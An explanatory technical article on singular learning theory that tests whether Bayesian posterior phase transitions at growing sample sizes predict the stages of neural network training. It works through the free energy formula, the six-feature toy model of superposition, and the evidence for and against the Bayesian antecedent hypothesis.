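# Testing whether Bayesian posteriors at growing sample sizes predict the stages of neural network training

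## Sample size, training time and the two sequences of solutions

Sumio Watanabe developed singular learning theory, the part of Bayesian statistics that deals with models, such as neural networks, in which many parameter settings give the same predictions. According to the theory, a Bayesian learner with few examples puts most of its probability on simple solutions that fit the data roughly. With more examples, the probability moves, sometimes abruptly, to complex solutions that fit better. Networks trained by gradient descent, the usual method, also pass through stages, and the later ones tend to be more accurate and more complex. Chen, Lau and colleagues (2023) proposed in *Dynamical versus Bayesian Phase Transitions in a Toy Model of Superposition* that when training moves a network from one kind of solution to another, a Bayesian learner should make the same change at some number of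 examples. Tests of this proposal compare the amount of data with training time, although these are different quantities.

### Loss, posterior and phase

A neural network has a long list of adjustable numbers, its parameters, written together as w. For each choice of w the network gives a probability p(y | x, w) to every output y for an input x. The training loss on n examples is the average of minus the log of the probability that the network gives to the correct outputs:

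Lₙ(w) = −(1/n) Σ log p(yᵢ | xᵢ, w)

The population loss L(w) is the same average over the whole distribution that the examples come from. Common losses such as mean squared error and cross-entropy fit this definition.

A Bayesian learner does not pick a single w. It starts from a prior φ(w), a probability distribution over parameters, and Bayes' rule turns the prior into a posterior, the distribution over parameters given the dataset Dₙ:

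p(w | Dₙ) ∝ exp(−n Lₙ(w)) φ(w)

The sample size multiplies the loss inside the exponential. If one parameter setting has a loss 0.01 lower than another, its posterior density is higher by a factor of about 2.7 with 100 examples and about 22,000 with 1,000 examples, ignoring the prior. The probability of a region also depends on its volume, so a large region of mediocre parameters can have a higher probability than a small region of good ones.

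A phase is a region of parameter space whose parameters implement one kind of solution. Chen and colleagues, who say they use the word "rather loosely", divide parameter space into finitely many regions, each with a point of lowest loss in its interior. The researcher chooses the regions, and the choice is useful only if most of the posterior probability within each region lies near the solution the region is named after.

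### Regular and singular models

*The Local Learning Coefficient* (Lau, Furman and colleagues, 2023) follows Watanabe in calling a model regular if different parameters always give different predictions and the Fisher information matrix is positive definite everywhere. This matrix measures how fast the predictions change as the parameters w move in each direction. Because it is positive definite in a regular model, every small move of the parameters measurably changes the predictions.

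In such a model, the Bernstein–von Mises theorem says that the posterior approaches a Gaussian around the best parameter w*, with covariance (n I(w*))⁻¹, where I is the Fisher information matrix, so its width shrinks like 1/√n. *Influence Dynamics and Stagewise Data Attribution* (Lee, Smith and colleagues, 2025) uses this as the contrast case, in which the posterior narrows around one solution rather than moving through a succession of them.

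Neural networks break both conditions, which makes them singular. If the outgoing weight of a hidden unit is zero, its incoming weights can take any value without changing the output. Exchanging two hidden units along with their weights also leaves the output unchanged. The best parameters then form curves and surfaces, which may cross one another. Near them, the loss does not have the bowl shape that the Gaussian approximation assumes.

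### Complexity as a volume exponent

The local learning coefficient (LLC), written λ, measures how degenerate the loss is around a given minimum w*. Take a small ball around w* and let V(ε) be the volume of the parameters in it whose loss exceeds that of w* by less than a tolerance ε. As ε goes to zero,

V(ε) ≈ c ε^λ (−log ε)^(m−1)

for some constant c, a rational number λ and a whole number m, the multiplicity. When m is 1, the volume simply scales as ε^λ.

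Lau and colleagues illustrate the definition with two loss functions of two parameters. For L = w₁² + w₂², the parameters within tolerance ε form a disc of area πε, so λ = 1. This is the regular case, in which λ is always half the number of parameters. For L = w₁²w₂⁴, the loss is zero along both axes, and the parameters within tolerance form a cross. Most of the cross's area is in the arm where w₂ is near zero, because the loss there rises only as the fourth power of w₂. The width of that arm is of order ε^(1/4), so λ = 1/4. Making the tolerance 10,000 times smaller reduces the disc's area by a factor of 10,000 but the cross's area by a factor of only about 10.

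A low λ therefore means that many nearby parameters do almost equally well, and that specifying the solution takes little information. Halving an already small tolerance takes roughly λ more bits. Two networks with the same number of parameters can have very different LLCs, and so can two solutions within one network. The LLC also depends on the data distribution, because the data determine the loss.

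### When the posterior changes phase

The local free energy of a phase is minus the log of its marginal likelihood, which is the integral of exp(−n Lₙ(w)) φ(w) over the region. The phase with the lowest free energy holds the most posterior probability. For large n, Watanabe's formula gives

Fₙ = n Lₙ(w*) + λ log n − (m − 1) log log n + terms of constant order

A rough argument shows where λ log n comes from. The exponential factor stays close to its maximum only for parameters whose loss is within about 1/n of the minimum. These parameters occupy a volume V(1/n), which is about n^(−λ), and the negative log of this volume is λ log n.

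Now let A be a simple phase with higher loss and B a complex phase with lower loss. Write ΔL = L(A) − L(B) for the loss saved by moving to B and Δλ = λ(B) − λ(A) for the complexity added; both are positive. Dropping the lower-order terms and treating training and population loss as equal,

F(A) − F(B) = n ΔL − Δλ log n

While this difference is negative, A holds more probability. When it is positive, B does. The two phases swap at the critical sample size, where

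n / log n = Δλ / ΔL

Such a swap is called a Bayesian transition. Chen and colleagues derive the condition for it in supervised learning. *Stagewise Reinforcement Learning and the Geometry of the Regret Landscape* (Elliott, Urdshals and colleagues, 2026) derives the counterpart for reinforcement learning, with regret (the shortfall from the best achievable reward) in place of loss.

In an invented example, phase B has a loss 0.01 lower than phase A's and an LLC 2 higher. The ratio of the LLC difference to the loss difference is 200, which puts the swap at about n = 1,460. The odds between the phases are the exponential of their free-energy difference, so they change quickly, from about 45 to 1 for A at n = 1,000 to about 120 to 1 for B at n = 2,000.

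With more than two phases, the ratio Δλ/ΔL also determines the order of the transitions. Chen and colleagues show that in a series of Bayesian transitions, each one must reduce the loss by less per unit of added complexity than the one before. The posterior can therefore skip a phase. If moving from A to B reduces the loss only a little per unit of complexity, and moving from B to a third phase C reduces it a lot, C overtakes A before B does, and B does not dominate at any n.

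Several things limit the reliability of a predicted critical sample size. The formula holds in the limit of large n, but the swap happens at a finite n. Elliott and colleagues treat the size of the neglected terms as an empirical question and point out that a different prior can delay or remove a transition. Chen and colleagues similarly regard the ratio Δλ/ΔL as the main determinant but say that the constant terms can matter a good deal at small n. The theorem also has conditions, including relatively finite variance. This condition holds automatically when the network can represent the true distribution exactly, but Lau and colleagues write that it is unclear how reasonable the assumption is for real data.

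Complexity does not always rise as n grows. If two phases have equal loss, the terms in n cancel, and only the λ log n terms and smaller terms distinguish the phases. A phase with a higher λ but favourable constants can then dominate the posterior at small n, with a simpler phase replacing it at larger n. Lee and colleagues call this a Type B transition. In the more usual Type A transition, complexity increases and loss falls.

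### Stages of training

A training run starts from an initial w, usually random. At each step the optimizer computes the gradient of the loss on a small batch of examples and changes w slightly to reduce that loss. The loss often stays nearly level and then drops fast. A training stage is a period between these periods of faster change, during which the network keeps one kind of structure or behaviour.

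Hoogland, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Loss Landscape Degeneracy Drives Stagewise Development in Transformers*, followed a language model of about 3 million parameters. In its first 900 steps it learned bigram statistics, or which token tends to follow the current one. From then until step 6,500 it learned common longer sequences and began to use the position of a token. Between steps 6,500 and 17,000 it built an induction circuit, a pair of cooperating components that finds an earlier occurrence of the current token and predicts that the token that followed it will come next. The researchers placed their boundaries at plateaus in the estimated LLC, so each of their stages is a period of change between two plateaus. The LLC fell instead of rising between steps 6,500 and 8,500, while the first half of the circuit was forming. The researchers describe a full theoretical account of such falls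 as an open problem.

Elliott and colleagues saw clearer steps in an agent that learns to reach a goal on a grid. At first the agent moved up or left with equal probability, regardless of where the goal was. Next it headed for the top-left corner, where the goal often lay, and passed through the goal on the way if it could. Finally it went straight to the goal. At each change, regret dropped sharply and the estimated LLC jumped. Within the last stage, however, the estimated LLC drifted down while the agent's behaviour stayed the same.

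### How the two settings differ

The posterior at sample size n depends only on the dataset, the model and the prior. It doesn't depend on any earlier state or on the order of the examples. The probability it assigns to a region of parameter space depends on how that region compares with all others, however distant. The posterior sequence is the succession of phases that dominate as n grows, so moving along it requires more data.

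A training run follows a single path that depends on the initialization, the optimizer, the learning rate, the order of the batches and the number of steps. The dataset often stays the same throughout. For example, a network trained for fifty passes over 1,000 examples goes through all its stages at a sample size of n = 1,000.

Comparing the two therefore requires a time map, a rule that assigns a sample size to each training step. Elliott and colleagues use the natural choice for training on fresh data, n = B·S, which is the number of samples used after S steps with batches of B. This count is correct, but a few gradient steps need not extract from those samples what Bayes' rule would. The closest counterpart of the posterior is the distribution of endpoints over many runs with different initializations and batches, and Elliott and colleagues note that nobody has yet formally characterized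 how that distribution relates to the posterior.

Researchers also use more local models. *Susceptibilities for Neural Networks Learning from Physical Data* (2026) defines a "local Bayesian model" on the neighbourhood of a checkpoint, a saved state of the network during training. Sampling from this model yields quantities such as the LLC. The model describes the region the optimizer has already reached, but does not show whether the full posterior would concentrate there at any n.

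The literature uses "phase transition" in both settings. In a Bayesian transition, two phases swap rank as n grows, at a definite critical sample size. In a training transition, which Chen and colleagues call a dynamical transition, the optimizer moves from near one critical point of the loss (where the gradient is zero) to near another. In physics the term describes systems of many particles, and the research agenda *Towards Developmental Interpretability* (2023) concedes that it has no meaningful sense for an individual particle, which is what a single run resembles. A sharp drop in a loss curve is even weaker evidence of a transition. According to the review *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), it does not imply that any individual component of the network changed abruptly.

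### Why agreement is plausible and does not follow

There is reason to expect the two sequences to agree, because both are linked to critical points of the loss. Singular learning theory ties the phases of the posterior to these points, which also shape the path of gradient descent and slow it down nearby. In the toy model of superposition, a very small autoencoder, Chen and colleagues found that one family of critical points explained both the posterior's phases and the plateaus in training. But the posterior and the optimizer need not move through these solutions in the same order, and the same researchers write that there is "no necessary relation" between the two kinds of transition. The posterior can shift between distant regions as soon as their free energies cross, while an optimizer has to travel from one to the other and may be stopped by a ridge of high loss.

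Agreement between the two sequences would be easier to defend if stochastic gradient descent sampled from the posterior. Older work models it as Langevin dynamics, which is gradient descent plus Gaussian noise and settles into a distribution with the same form as the posterior. *Almost Bayesian* (2025) objects that the best-known version of this argument needs quadratic minima, which degenerate networks lack. *Why SGD is not Brownian Motion* (2026) adds that at finite learning rates the Langevin approximation does not faithfully reproduce the algorithm's steps.

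The link is incomplete even for true Langevin dynamics. In *Langevin dynamics along the zero set of real-analytic potentials*, Larsson (2026) studied how such a process moves among parameters of zero loss when the learning rate is small. Larsson derived a candidate limit that drifts towards points of lower LLC, which the free energy formula also favours when losses are equal. But this analysis concerns the loss on one fixed sample, whereas the Bayesian theory concerns the population loss as samples accumulate. Larsson leaves a rigorous connection between the two as an open problem.

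In deep linear networks, the case that theorists understand best, training can pass from one saddle point to the next, and under some hypotheses every local minimum is a global one. The intermediate plateaus are then not local minima, but the LLC and the free energy formula both presuppose a local minimum. How long a run stays near a saddle depends on how closely it approaches and how steeply the loss falls in the escape directions, and the ratio Δλ/ΔL, which sets the critical sample size, determines neither.

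## A toy model in which both sequences were measured

In the toy model of superposition, researchers can calculate the loss and complexity of the main solutions, sample the whole posterior and observe training. Chen and colleagues did all three and found that the two sequences share one family of solutions but differ near the end.

### Six features in two dimensions

The network is an autoencoder: it compresses six input numbers, or features, into two and then tries to reconstruct the original six. Its output is

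f(x) = ReLU(WᵀWx + b)

where W is a matrix with two rows and six columns, b is a list of six biases, and ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. This makes 18 parameters. Each input has only one nonzero feature, equally likely to be any of the six, with a value drawn uniformly between 0 and 1. The loss L is the average squared error of the reconstruction.

Each column of W is an arrow in the plane representing one feature. When feature i has the value x, output j is ReLU(x Wᵢ·Wⱼ + bⱼ). If two arrows are less than 90 degrees apart, each feature produces a false signal in the other's output. Four arrows at right angles avoid this. With five or six arrows, the network needs negative biases to suppress the false signals, but those biases also distort the true signals.

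In the relevant solutions, the arrow tips form the corners of a regular polygon. Chen and colleagues proved that these polygons are critical points of the loss and catalogued 18 families of them. The 4-gon reconstructs four features perfectly and leaves out two. Each omitted feature adds 1/18 to the loss because it is active in a sixth of the inputs and has a mean square of 1/3 when active.

A plus sign in a solution's name marks an ignored feature whose bias is 1/12, the feature's average value. The network always outputs this value for that feature, which reduces the loss slightly. A minus sign marks a 4-gon corner whose bias is so negative that the output for that feature is always zero, so the 4⁻-gon represents only three features.

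| Solution | Treatment of the sixth feature | LLC λ | Loss L |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5-gon | ignores it | 7 | 0.06874 |
| 5⁺-gon | outputs its average | 8.5 | 0.06180 |
| 6-gon | represents it | 8.5 | 0.04819 |

For these three solutions, the LLC is half the number of independent directions in which the loss rises. Rotating the 6-gon leaves the loss unchanged, but the other 17 directions raise it, so λ = 17/2 = 8.5. The 5-gon has three more flat directions, because its sixth bias can take any negative value and its sixth arrow can move within limits, so λ = 14/2 = 7. In the 5⁺-gon, the sixth bias and arrow have fixed values, so λ is 8.5 again. Outputting the average of the sixth feature adds as much complexity as representing it, but reduces the loss about a third as much.

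### Sampling the posterior

Chen and colleagues measured the posterior with the No-U-Turn Sampler (NUTS), a Markov chain method that uses gradients to make long moves through parameter space. The prior on each parameter was a standard normal distribution. They generated ten datasets for each sample size. On each dataset they ran six chains from random starting points and kept 3,000 samples in total.

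They assigned each sample to a phase by counting the positive biases and the corners of the convex hull (the outline of the six arrow tips). These counts can mislabel a sample that is far from a regular polygon. As a check, they projected the samples onto a plane with t-SNE, a method that puts similar items close together, and inspected samples from each cluster.

The 6-gon replaced the 5-gon as the most common solution between n = 600 and n = 700. The free energy formula, with constants included, predicts this change at n = 601. The 5⁺-gon was present throughout this range but always much rarer. In a version with five features, the 5-gon directly replaced the 4-gon. The 4⁺-gon has a lower loss than the 4-gon but never dominated, which also agrees with the theory.

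The method works only within a limited range of n. Below about n = 400, the posterior is so spread out that many samples lie far from any known polygon, and 4-gon variants that the classification leaves out begin to appear. Chen and colleagues warn against reading much into the results there. At large n, the chains get stuck. In a run at n = 4,000, most of them started in the 5⁺ region and rarely left it, so the measured proportions mainly reflected where the chains started.

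This experiment is the main evidence that the theory describes real posteriors at moderate n. Elliott and colleagues cite it as verifying the theory for Bayesian learning in small models, but they describe the link to stages of gradient training as conjectural.

### Where the predicted 601 comes from

Going from the 5-gon to the 6-gon adds 1.5 to the LLC and lowers the loss by 0.02055, so Δλ/ΔL is about 73. The leading-order rule, n / log n = Δλ/ΔL, therefore puts the swap near n = 445, not 601.

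The constant terms make up the difference. Chen and colleagues assume that the largest of them comes from the prior, which gives large parameters a low density. For a standard normal prior, the contribution is half the squared length of the parameter vector. The 6-gon has longer arrows than the 5-gon (1.32 against 1.17) and larger biases (−0.62 against −0.28), so its constant is 6.378 and the 5-gon's is 3.624. The prior density at the 6-gon is therefore about one sixteenth of that at the 5-gon. The condition for the swap becomes

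0.02055 n = 1.5 log n + 2.754

and its solution is n = 601. The prior delays the swap by about 156 examples, or a third of the leading-order value.

Three digits overstate the precision of this number. The 5-gon's constant is only a lower bound, because its sixth bias can be a large negative number. The calculation also omits other constants, such as those that depend on how steeply the loss rises around each polygon.

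A factor of one half causes a larger uncertainty. Chen and colleagues define the model's probability for an input as proportional to exp(−½‖x − f(x)‖²), which makes the negative log-likelihood half the squared error, but they use the full squared error as L. Restoring the half reduces the loss difference to 0.01028 and moves the leading-order swap to about n = 1,010. Including the same prior constants then moves it to about 1,317.

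The measured swap, at sample sizes of 600 to 700, fits the prediction made without the factor of one half. But the description of the sampling refers to the likelihood that includes that factor. If the sampler used that likelihood, the prediction should have been about twice what the researchers measured, and the close match is partly luck. The match holds if the sampler used the full squared error instead.

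The samples at n = 1,000 give some support for including the half, because they still contained a minor cluster of 5-gons and a few 5⁺-gons. Without the half, the formula gives odds of about 1,700 to 1 for the 6-gon over the 5-gon and about 50,000 to 1 over the 5⁺-gon, so 3,000 samples should contain almost none of either. With the half, the odds change more slowly as n grows. Random differences between datasets could also explain the leftover samples. The 5-gon phase comes before the 6-gon phase with or without the half.

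### Training on the same problem

For the training runs, Chen and colleagues drew 1,000 examples and used stochastic gradient descent with batches of 20 and a learning rate of 0.005. Each run made 4,500 passes over the data, or 225,000 steps. The runs started from a 4-gon plus a little random noise, which was meant to send them through high-loss solutions early. Even so, most of the 30 random seeds produced no transition. The appendix shows seven runs that had one.

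A further experiment started 400 runs from samples of the posterior at n = 100 and trained each for 5,000 passes over a dataset of the same size. Nearly level stretches of the loss again matched the catalogued polygons. Across both experiments the researchers list these transitions:

- 4⁺⁺⁻⁻⁻ → 4⁺⁻⁻ → 4⁻
- 4⁺⁻⁻⁻ → 4⁻⁻
- 4⁺⁺⁻⁻ → 4⁺⁻ → 4
- 4⁺⁺⁻ → 4⁺ → 5 → 5⁺

Seven of the eight transitions add one represented feature. In the other, from 5 to 5⁺, the network starts to output the average of the sixth feature. This transition appears in the list but not in any of the individual runs shown.

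In all eight, the loss falls and the estimated LLC rises. The estimates come from stochastic gradient Langevin dynamics (SGLD), which samples near a parameter setting. A true LLC cannot be negative, but some estimates for 4-gons along the training runs were, because the sampler had moved from the solution under study to one with lower loss. Smaller steps reduced the problem, and the ranking of the solutions agreed with theory.

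Every run used a fixed set of 1,000 examples, so no time map connects its training steps to sample sizes. The experiment can compare the order of the solutions but not their timing.

### The missing transition from 5 to 6

The posterior moves from the 5-gon to the 6-gon, but no training run made that move. Training went from the 5-gon to the 5⁺-gon instead.

At leading order, the 5⁺-gon can never dominate the posterior, because it has the same LLC as the 6-gon and a higher loss, and so a higher free energy at every n. Including the prior constants changes this only below about n = 200, where the 5-gon has a lower free energy than either. The 5⁺-gon's loss is 0.00694 lower than the 5-gon's and its LLC is 1.5 higher, so it overtakes the 5-gon when n/log n reaches 216, near n = 1,594, but the 6-gon becomes dominant at a much smaller n.

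The conflict is sharper at n = 1,000, the sample size of the training runs. The sampled posterior there consists mostly of 6-gons, and by the formula the 5-gon is about 30 times as probable as the 5⁺-gon. Yet training moved from the 5-gon to the less probable 5⁺-gon and did not reach the more probable 6-gon.

The shape of the loss may explain why training has difficulty moving from the 5-gon to the 6-gon. Chen and colleagues show that at the 5⁺-gon the loss curves upwards in every direction except rotation. The 5⁺-gon is therefore a local minimum, and a run that reaches it has to increase its loss before it can get to the 6-gon. Inside the 5-gon phase, the sixth output is zero for every input, and small changes to its bias or arrow don't affect the loss, so the gradient gives no direction for growing a sixth corner. The sampling chains that stayed in the 5⁺ region at n = 4,000 had similar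 difficulty. The researchers suggest that the transition from 5 to 6 may occur in training, but with a low probability per step.

A later replication supports the view that the optimizer is responsible for the missing transition. In *toy models of superposition 2*, Neubauer and Assis reproduced the original results and then trained 200 networks from noisy 4-gons at each of several levels of sparsity (how rarely several features are active at once). Their features take only the values 0 and 1, so their losses are not comparable with the original ones. At high sparsity the best solution was still a hexagon, but training seldom found it. Many networks had at least one dead unit, whose output stays at zero, and these units seemed to be the main reason for the higher losses. In a few extra runs, a learning rate of 0.05 instead of 0.005 produced hexagons more often. This informal check suggests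 that the missing transition depends on the training settings, which do not enter the posterior.

### How the antecedent hypothesis survives

Chen and colleagues propose the Bayesian antecedent hypothesis, which says that a transition between two phases in training has an antecedent, a Bayesian transition between the same two phases. The hypothesis does not say that every Bayesian transition has a counterpart in training, so one without a counterpart, such as the transition from 5 to 6, does not contradict it.

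The transition from 5 to 5⁺ passes because of how the researchers define a Bayesian transition. They rank all phases by free energy and count any swap between two of them as a local transition, wherever they rank. A transition is global if the dominant phase changes. The swap of 5 and 5⁺ near n = 1,594 is only local, because at that sample size the formula favors the 6-gon over either of them by more than 100 million to one. The antecedent exists in the free energies, but a learner who drew samples from the posterior would almost never see it.

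The step from 5 to 5⁺ would have refuted the hypothesis if it had required global transitions. The researchers' version mainly requires that the LLC rises when the loss falls. They tested this by plotting the free energies of each pair of phases, including prior constants and the uncertainty of the estimated LLCs, and looking for a crossing. They judge that six of the eight training transitions have antecedents.

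In the longest chain, the swaps also occur in the same order as in training. The swap from 4⁺ to 5 comes near n = 380 (327 without the constants), well before the swap from 5 to 5⁺. But the researchers distrust the comparison between the formula and the posterior in the range that includes n = 380.

The transitions 4⁺⁺⁻⁻⁻ → 4⁺⁻⁻ and 4⁺⁻⁻⁻ → 4⁻⁻ remain inconclusive. In the second, the estimated LLC rises only from 1.62 to 1.69, with standard deviations of about 0.9. With these estimates and the prior constants, the free energies cross at around n = 14, where a large-n approximation is not very reliable. Without the constants, they do not cross.

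The other transitions that involve 4-gons are better supported but also rely on estimates. The loss is not analytic at a 4-gon, meaning that no single power series describes it there, and the theoretical LLCs of the 4-gons with six features are unknown. This affects seven of the eight training transitions. Only the step from 5 to 5⁺ has exact LLCs on both sides.

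## What the correspondence claims and what would refute it

In the toy model, the optimizer and the posterior ended at different solutions, yet the Bayesian antecedent hypothesis survived because it is a weak claim. Chen and colleagues put it in one sentence: dynamical transitions "encountered in neural network training have Bayesian antecedents". The sentence leaves open when the transitions happen and in what order. A claim that training follows the posterior can mean this or something much stronger, so it helps to separate four versions:

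1. The antecedent claim: every training transition has a Bayesian antecedent.
2. The same-order claim: the training transitions also happen in the order of their antecedents' critical sample sizes.
3. The shared-map claim: a single time map connects training steps with critical sample sizes for all structures, and it carries over to new runs.
4. The known-map claim: researchers know this map before training, so critical sample sizes predict the steps at which structures appear.

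Each claim includes those above it in the list, so a result that refutes one also refutes all those below it.

| Claim | Permits | Forbids | Refuting result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Antecedent | Bayesian transitions that training never makes; any order and timing | A training transition between two phases that never swap in the posterior | The free energies of the two phases do not cross at any n above an agreed minimum |
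| 2. Same order | Any spacing between transitions | A training order that reverses the order of critical sample sizes | X appears before Y in nearly every run, but Y clearly has the smaller critical sample size |
| 3. Shared map | Any increasing map, fitted on some structures or runs | A separate map for each structure or run | A map fitted on some runs misses the steps in other runs by more than the agreed margin |
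| 4. Known map | Errors within a margin stated in advance | Adjusting the map after training | Structures appear outside the predicted ranges of steps |

Nobody has derived any of these claims from singular learning theory. In Filan's interview *Singular Learning Theory with Daniel Murfet*, one of the researchers behind the hypothesis called the step from the posterior to training stages a prediction to test that has no rigorous justification. Larsson writes that there was little reason in advance to expect stochastic gradient descent to prefer degenerate solutions, although evidence that it does is growing.

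### Training transitions without an antecedent

The antecedent claim is that every transition in training has a matching Bayesian transition, but not that every Bayesian transition appears in training. Bayesian transitions that no run makes, such as the toy model's step to the hexagon, therefore do not refute it.

Carroll, Hoogland and colleagues (2025), in *Dynamics of Transient Structure in In-Context Linear Regression Transformers*, found another such case. They trained small transformers to solve regression problems from examples in the input. A network could learn ridge regression, which works on any problem of this kind, or memorize the particular problems in its training data, which gives a lower loss. The free energy formula implies that the posterior should favor memorization once n is large enough, however many problems there are. But networks trained on 362 or more problems learned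 ridge regression and were still using it when training ended. The antecedent claim is consistent with this result, and would also be consistent with a training run that had no transitions.

The claim rules out some transitions. Suppose training moves from phase A to phase B and the loss falls. As before, ΔL is the decrease in loss, Δλ is the increase in LLC, and the phases swap where n / log n = Δλ/ΔL. If B has a lower LLC than A, the right-hand side is negative. B then has the lower free energy at every n, so the phases never swap and the transition has no antecedent. There is also no antecedent if the ratio is positive but below about 2.7, the smallest value that n / log n can take. The increase in LLC is then so small relative to the decrease in loss that the posterior concentrates on B from the start.

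The constant terms in the free energy can change this conclusion. Suppose B's loss is 0.01 lower than A's and its LLC is 2 lower, but its constant term is 5 higher. The free energies then cross between n = 11 and n = 12, and A has more probability below that point. With a suitable constant, almost any training transition has an antecedent at some tiny n, where the large-n formula is unreliable. A test therefore needs to set a minimum n and ignore crossings below it.

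The same question arises for grokking, in which a network first memorizes its training examples and much later switches to a general rule that fits them equally well. Carroll and colleagues describe the general rule as the simpler solution, so an antecedent would have to be a Type B transition. Such transitions depend on the lower-order terms, which researchers rarely measure, and so does whether grokking counts for or against the antecedent claim.

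Hoogland and colleagues estimated that the LLC of their language model fell between steps 6,500 and 8,500. This fall would count as a counterexample only if the network moved between two distinct phases during that period.

The claim would also fail if a network changed abruptly during training where the posterior changes gradually with sample size. *Phase Transitions in Attention* (Lavie, Fischer and colleagues, 2026) derives the posterior for a one-layer network that learns to copy the previous token. The network's attention mechanism determines how much each position draws on every other position. With softmax attention, the usual kind, the posterior jumps to the copying pattern at about 300 training sequences, whereas with linear attention, a simplified kind, the copying pattern strengthens smoothly as the data grow. An abrupt switch to copying during the training of a linear-attention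 network would therefore have no matching jump in the posterior.

### Order and time maps

The same-order claim can be tested at leading order by plotting each phase's loss against its LLC and connecting the phases in the order training visits them. Each successive Bayesian transition reduces the loss by less per unit of added complexity, so if the two orders match, the line must fall steeply at first and then flatten. If a steeper segment follows a flatter one, training made those two transitions in the opposite order from the posterior.

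A match in the order of a few structures is weak evidence, because three structures fall into the right order by chance one time in six, and five do so one time in 120. Lavie and colleagues point out that the stages in their linear-attention theory resemble those other researchers observed during training, in which the network ignores the context, then uses all of it equally, then attends to one position. Only three stages match here, and the first had to come first because the network can't use its context before it has learned to.

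For a single run, the shared-map claim is equivalent to the same-order claim, although it looks much stronger. Suppose the two orders agree, so that the run makes transitions at steps t₁ < t₂ < … < tₖ and their antecedents have critical sample sizes n₁ < n₂ < … < nₖ. Joining consecutive points (tᵢ, nᵢ) with straight lines gives an increasing function that maps each transition step to its antecedent's critical size, so it is a time map with a perfect fit. If the orders disagree, no increasing function fits.

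Leaving out one structure does not help if the map can have any shape. Suppose structures X, Y and Z have critical sizes of 500, 2,000 and 8,000, and X appears at step 1,000 and Z at step 16,000. An unrestricted map predicts only that Y will appear between those steps, which repeats the claim that the order is the same. If the map has to be a straight line, n = 0.5t fits X and Z and predicts Y at step 4,000. Finding Y at step 12,000 would refute this map even though the order was right.

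A time map therefore adds a testable claim only if researchers fit it to some structures or runs and check it against others. It must also have fewer free parameters than there are transitions to fit. *In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally* (Wurgaft, Lubana and colleagues, 2025) tested a power-law map in this way, though with a complexity measure other than the LLC.

The new runs should differ from the old ones in a way that changes the critical sample sizes. Repeating a run with another random seed mainly measures noise. If researchers instead make one pattern in the data more common, its critical sample size falls, and the old map from sample size to training step gives a new step at which the pattern should appear.

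Two theoretical results suggest how a shared map could fail even if the order of the stages is right. For linear attention and long sequences, Lavie and colleagues find that the amount of data a network needs before it uses its context grows as V², where V is the vocabulary size, and hardly depends on the sequence length L. The amount needed for copying grows as L^(3/2) V^(1/2). They also cite an analysis of a simplified linear transformer in which the training times for these two stages are proportional to L and L², respectively. If both results held for one network, increasing L would delay the use of context in training while hardly changing its critical sample size, so no single increasing map could work for all sequence lengths. The two analyses treat different networks, so they do not refute the shared-map claim, but experimenters could test it by varying L in one network.

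A stricter version of the claim also applies to structures that never appear in the network. It fails if the map reaches a structure's critical sample size and the network still lacks that structure, as it would for the hexagon in the toy model.

### Predicting training steps in advance

When training uses fresh data, the sample size corresponding to each step can be calculated in advance as n = B·S (batch size times steps). With batches of 20, a structure with a critical sample size of 1,460 should appear around step 73.

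Elliott and colleagues describe this map but do not use it to predict steps. They take only qualitative predictions from the theory, and these agree with the drops in regret and simultaneous jumps in the LLC. An antecedent requires both changes together, so the result supports the antecedent claim. It provides little evidence about the known-map claim, which would require calculating critical sample sizes before training.

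The true n may be lower than this count, because gradient steps can extract less information from the examples than Bayes' rule does, and no theory yet predicts how much less. *Almost Bayesian* connects the geometry of the loss to the optimizer's movement, but it models late training, and many structures form earlier. Researchers could correct the count by a factor estimated from the runs, but they would then be testing the shared-map claim.

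### Easy and frequent patterns

Several other theories also predict that simple solutions come before complex ones, so agreement between the posterior and training is evidence for the correspondence only where those theories predict something else.

One alternative is that any learner picks up easy or common patterns first. *Position* (2026), a paper that argues for studying how networks change during training, cites evidence that networks learn simple statistics before more complicated relations, starting with differences between class averages and then how the inputs vary together. The paper also raises the possibility that networks just learn the most frequent patterns first, and that these tend to be simple in natural data.

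Quite different language models learn tasks in a similar order. *What Do Language Models Learn and When?* (2026) recorded when models from four families, with 410 million to 13 billion parameters, reached fixed accuracy thresholds on a set of tasks. The orders had a rank correlation of 0.81 across 45 pairs of models. One model's order therefore predicts another's well, without any LLC or posterior. An order calculated from the posterior needs to be more accurate than this simple predictor, or correct in cases that predictor gets wrong.

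Changing only the frequency of a pattern is a poor way to separate the two explanations, because frequency is already part of the free energy formula. Suppose that a pattern occurs in a fraction f of the examples and that learning it reduces the loss by g on each of them. The loss saved is then ΔL = f·g, and the condition for the swap becomes

f·n = (Δλ/g) log n

The left-hand side is the number of times the pattern has occurred. With Δλ = 2 and g = 0.1, a pattern in a tenth of the examples has a critical sample size of about 1,460, reached after 146 occurrences. A pattern in a hundredth of the examples has a critical sample size of about 19,800, reached after 198 occurrences. The rule "learn a pattern after it has occurred about 170 times" would give almost the same predictions.

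The explanations make different predictions when two patterns have the same frequency and the same gain per occurrence but differ in complexity. If frequency and gain alone matter, the network should learn both at about the same time. Under the free energy formula, tripling Δλ from 2 to 6 for the more common pattern raises its critical size from about 1,460 to about 5,100.

This still leaves the theory that learners prefer easy patterns, since a more complex pattern is usually also harder. *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias* (Marty, Elmoznino et al., 2026) develops a precise version that treats learning as compression, in which the learner minimizes the length of its hypothesis plus the length of the data encoded with that hypothesis. A short, crude hypothesis gives the smallest total when there is little data, but as the data grow, a longer one eventually shortens the encoded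 data by more than its own added length. On a partly synthetic benchmark, neural networks moved through the same sequence of features as the best compressors of this kind. The theory therefore predicts, without using the LLC, a sequence of solutions as the data grow.

Changing the architecture can distinguish between the two accounts. Carroll and colleagues point out that the LLC depends on the architecture, so the same pattern may raise it a little in one network and a lot in another. Researchers could look for two architectures whose Δλ/ΔL ratios rank the same patterns differently. If the order of learning changes to match, that favors the posterior account. If both networks learn the patterns in the same order, the difficulty of the data itself explains the result better.

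### Larger loss reductions

A second alternative is that training first makes whichever change reduces the loss most, regardless of how much complexity it adds. The posterior ranks changes by Δλ/ΔL, so the two predictions agree when all structures add about the same complexity. They can differ when a change that reduces the loss a lot also adds a lot of complexity.

| Structure | Loss saved ΔL | Complexity added Δλ | Δλ/ΔL | Critical sample size |
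|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | 0.02 | 10 | 500 | about 4,170 |
| Q | 0.01 | 2 | 200 | about 1,460 |

In this invented example, P comes first if loss alone determines the order, but Q comes first according to the free energy formula. A useful experiment needs several pairs like this. If researchers choose structures without checking for such pairs, the ranking by loss may match the ranking by critical sample size almost everywhere, and a good result would then support both explanations equally.

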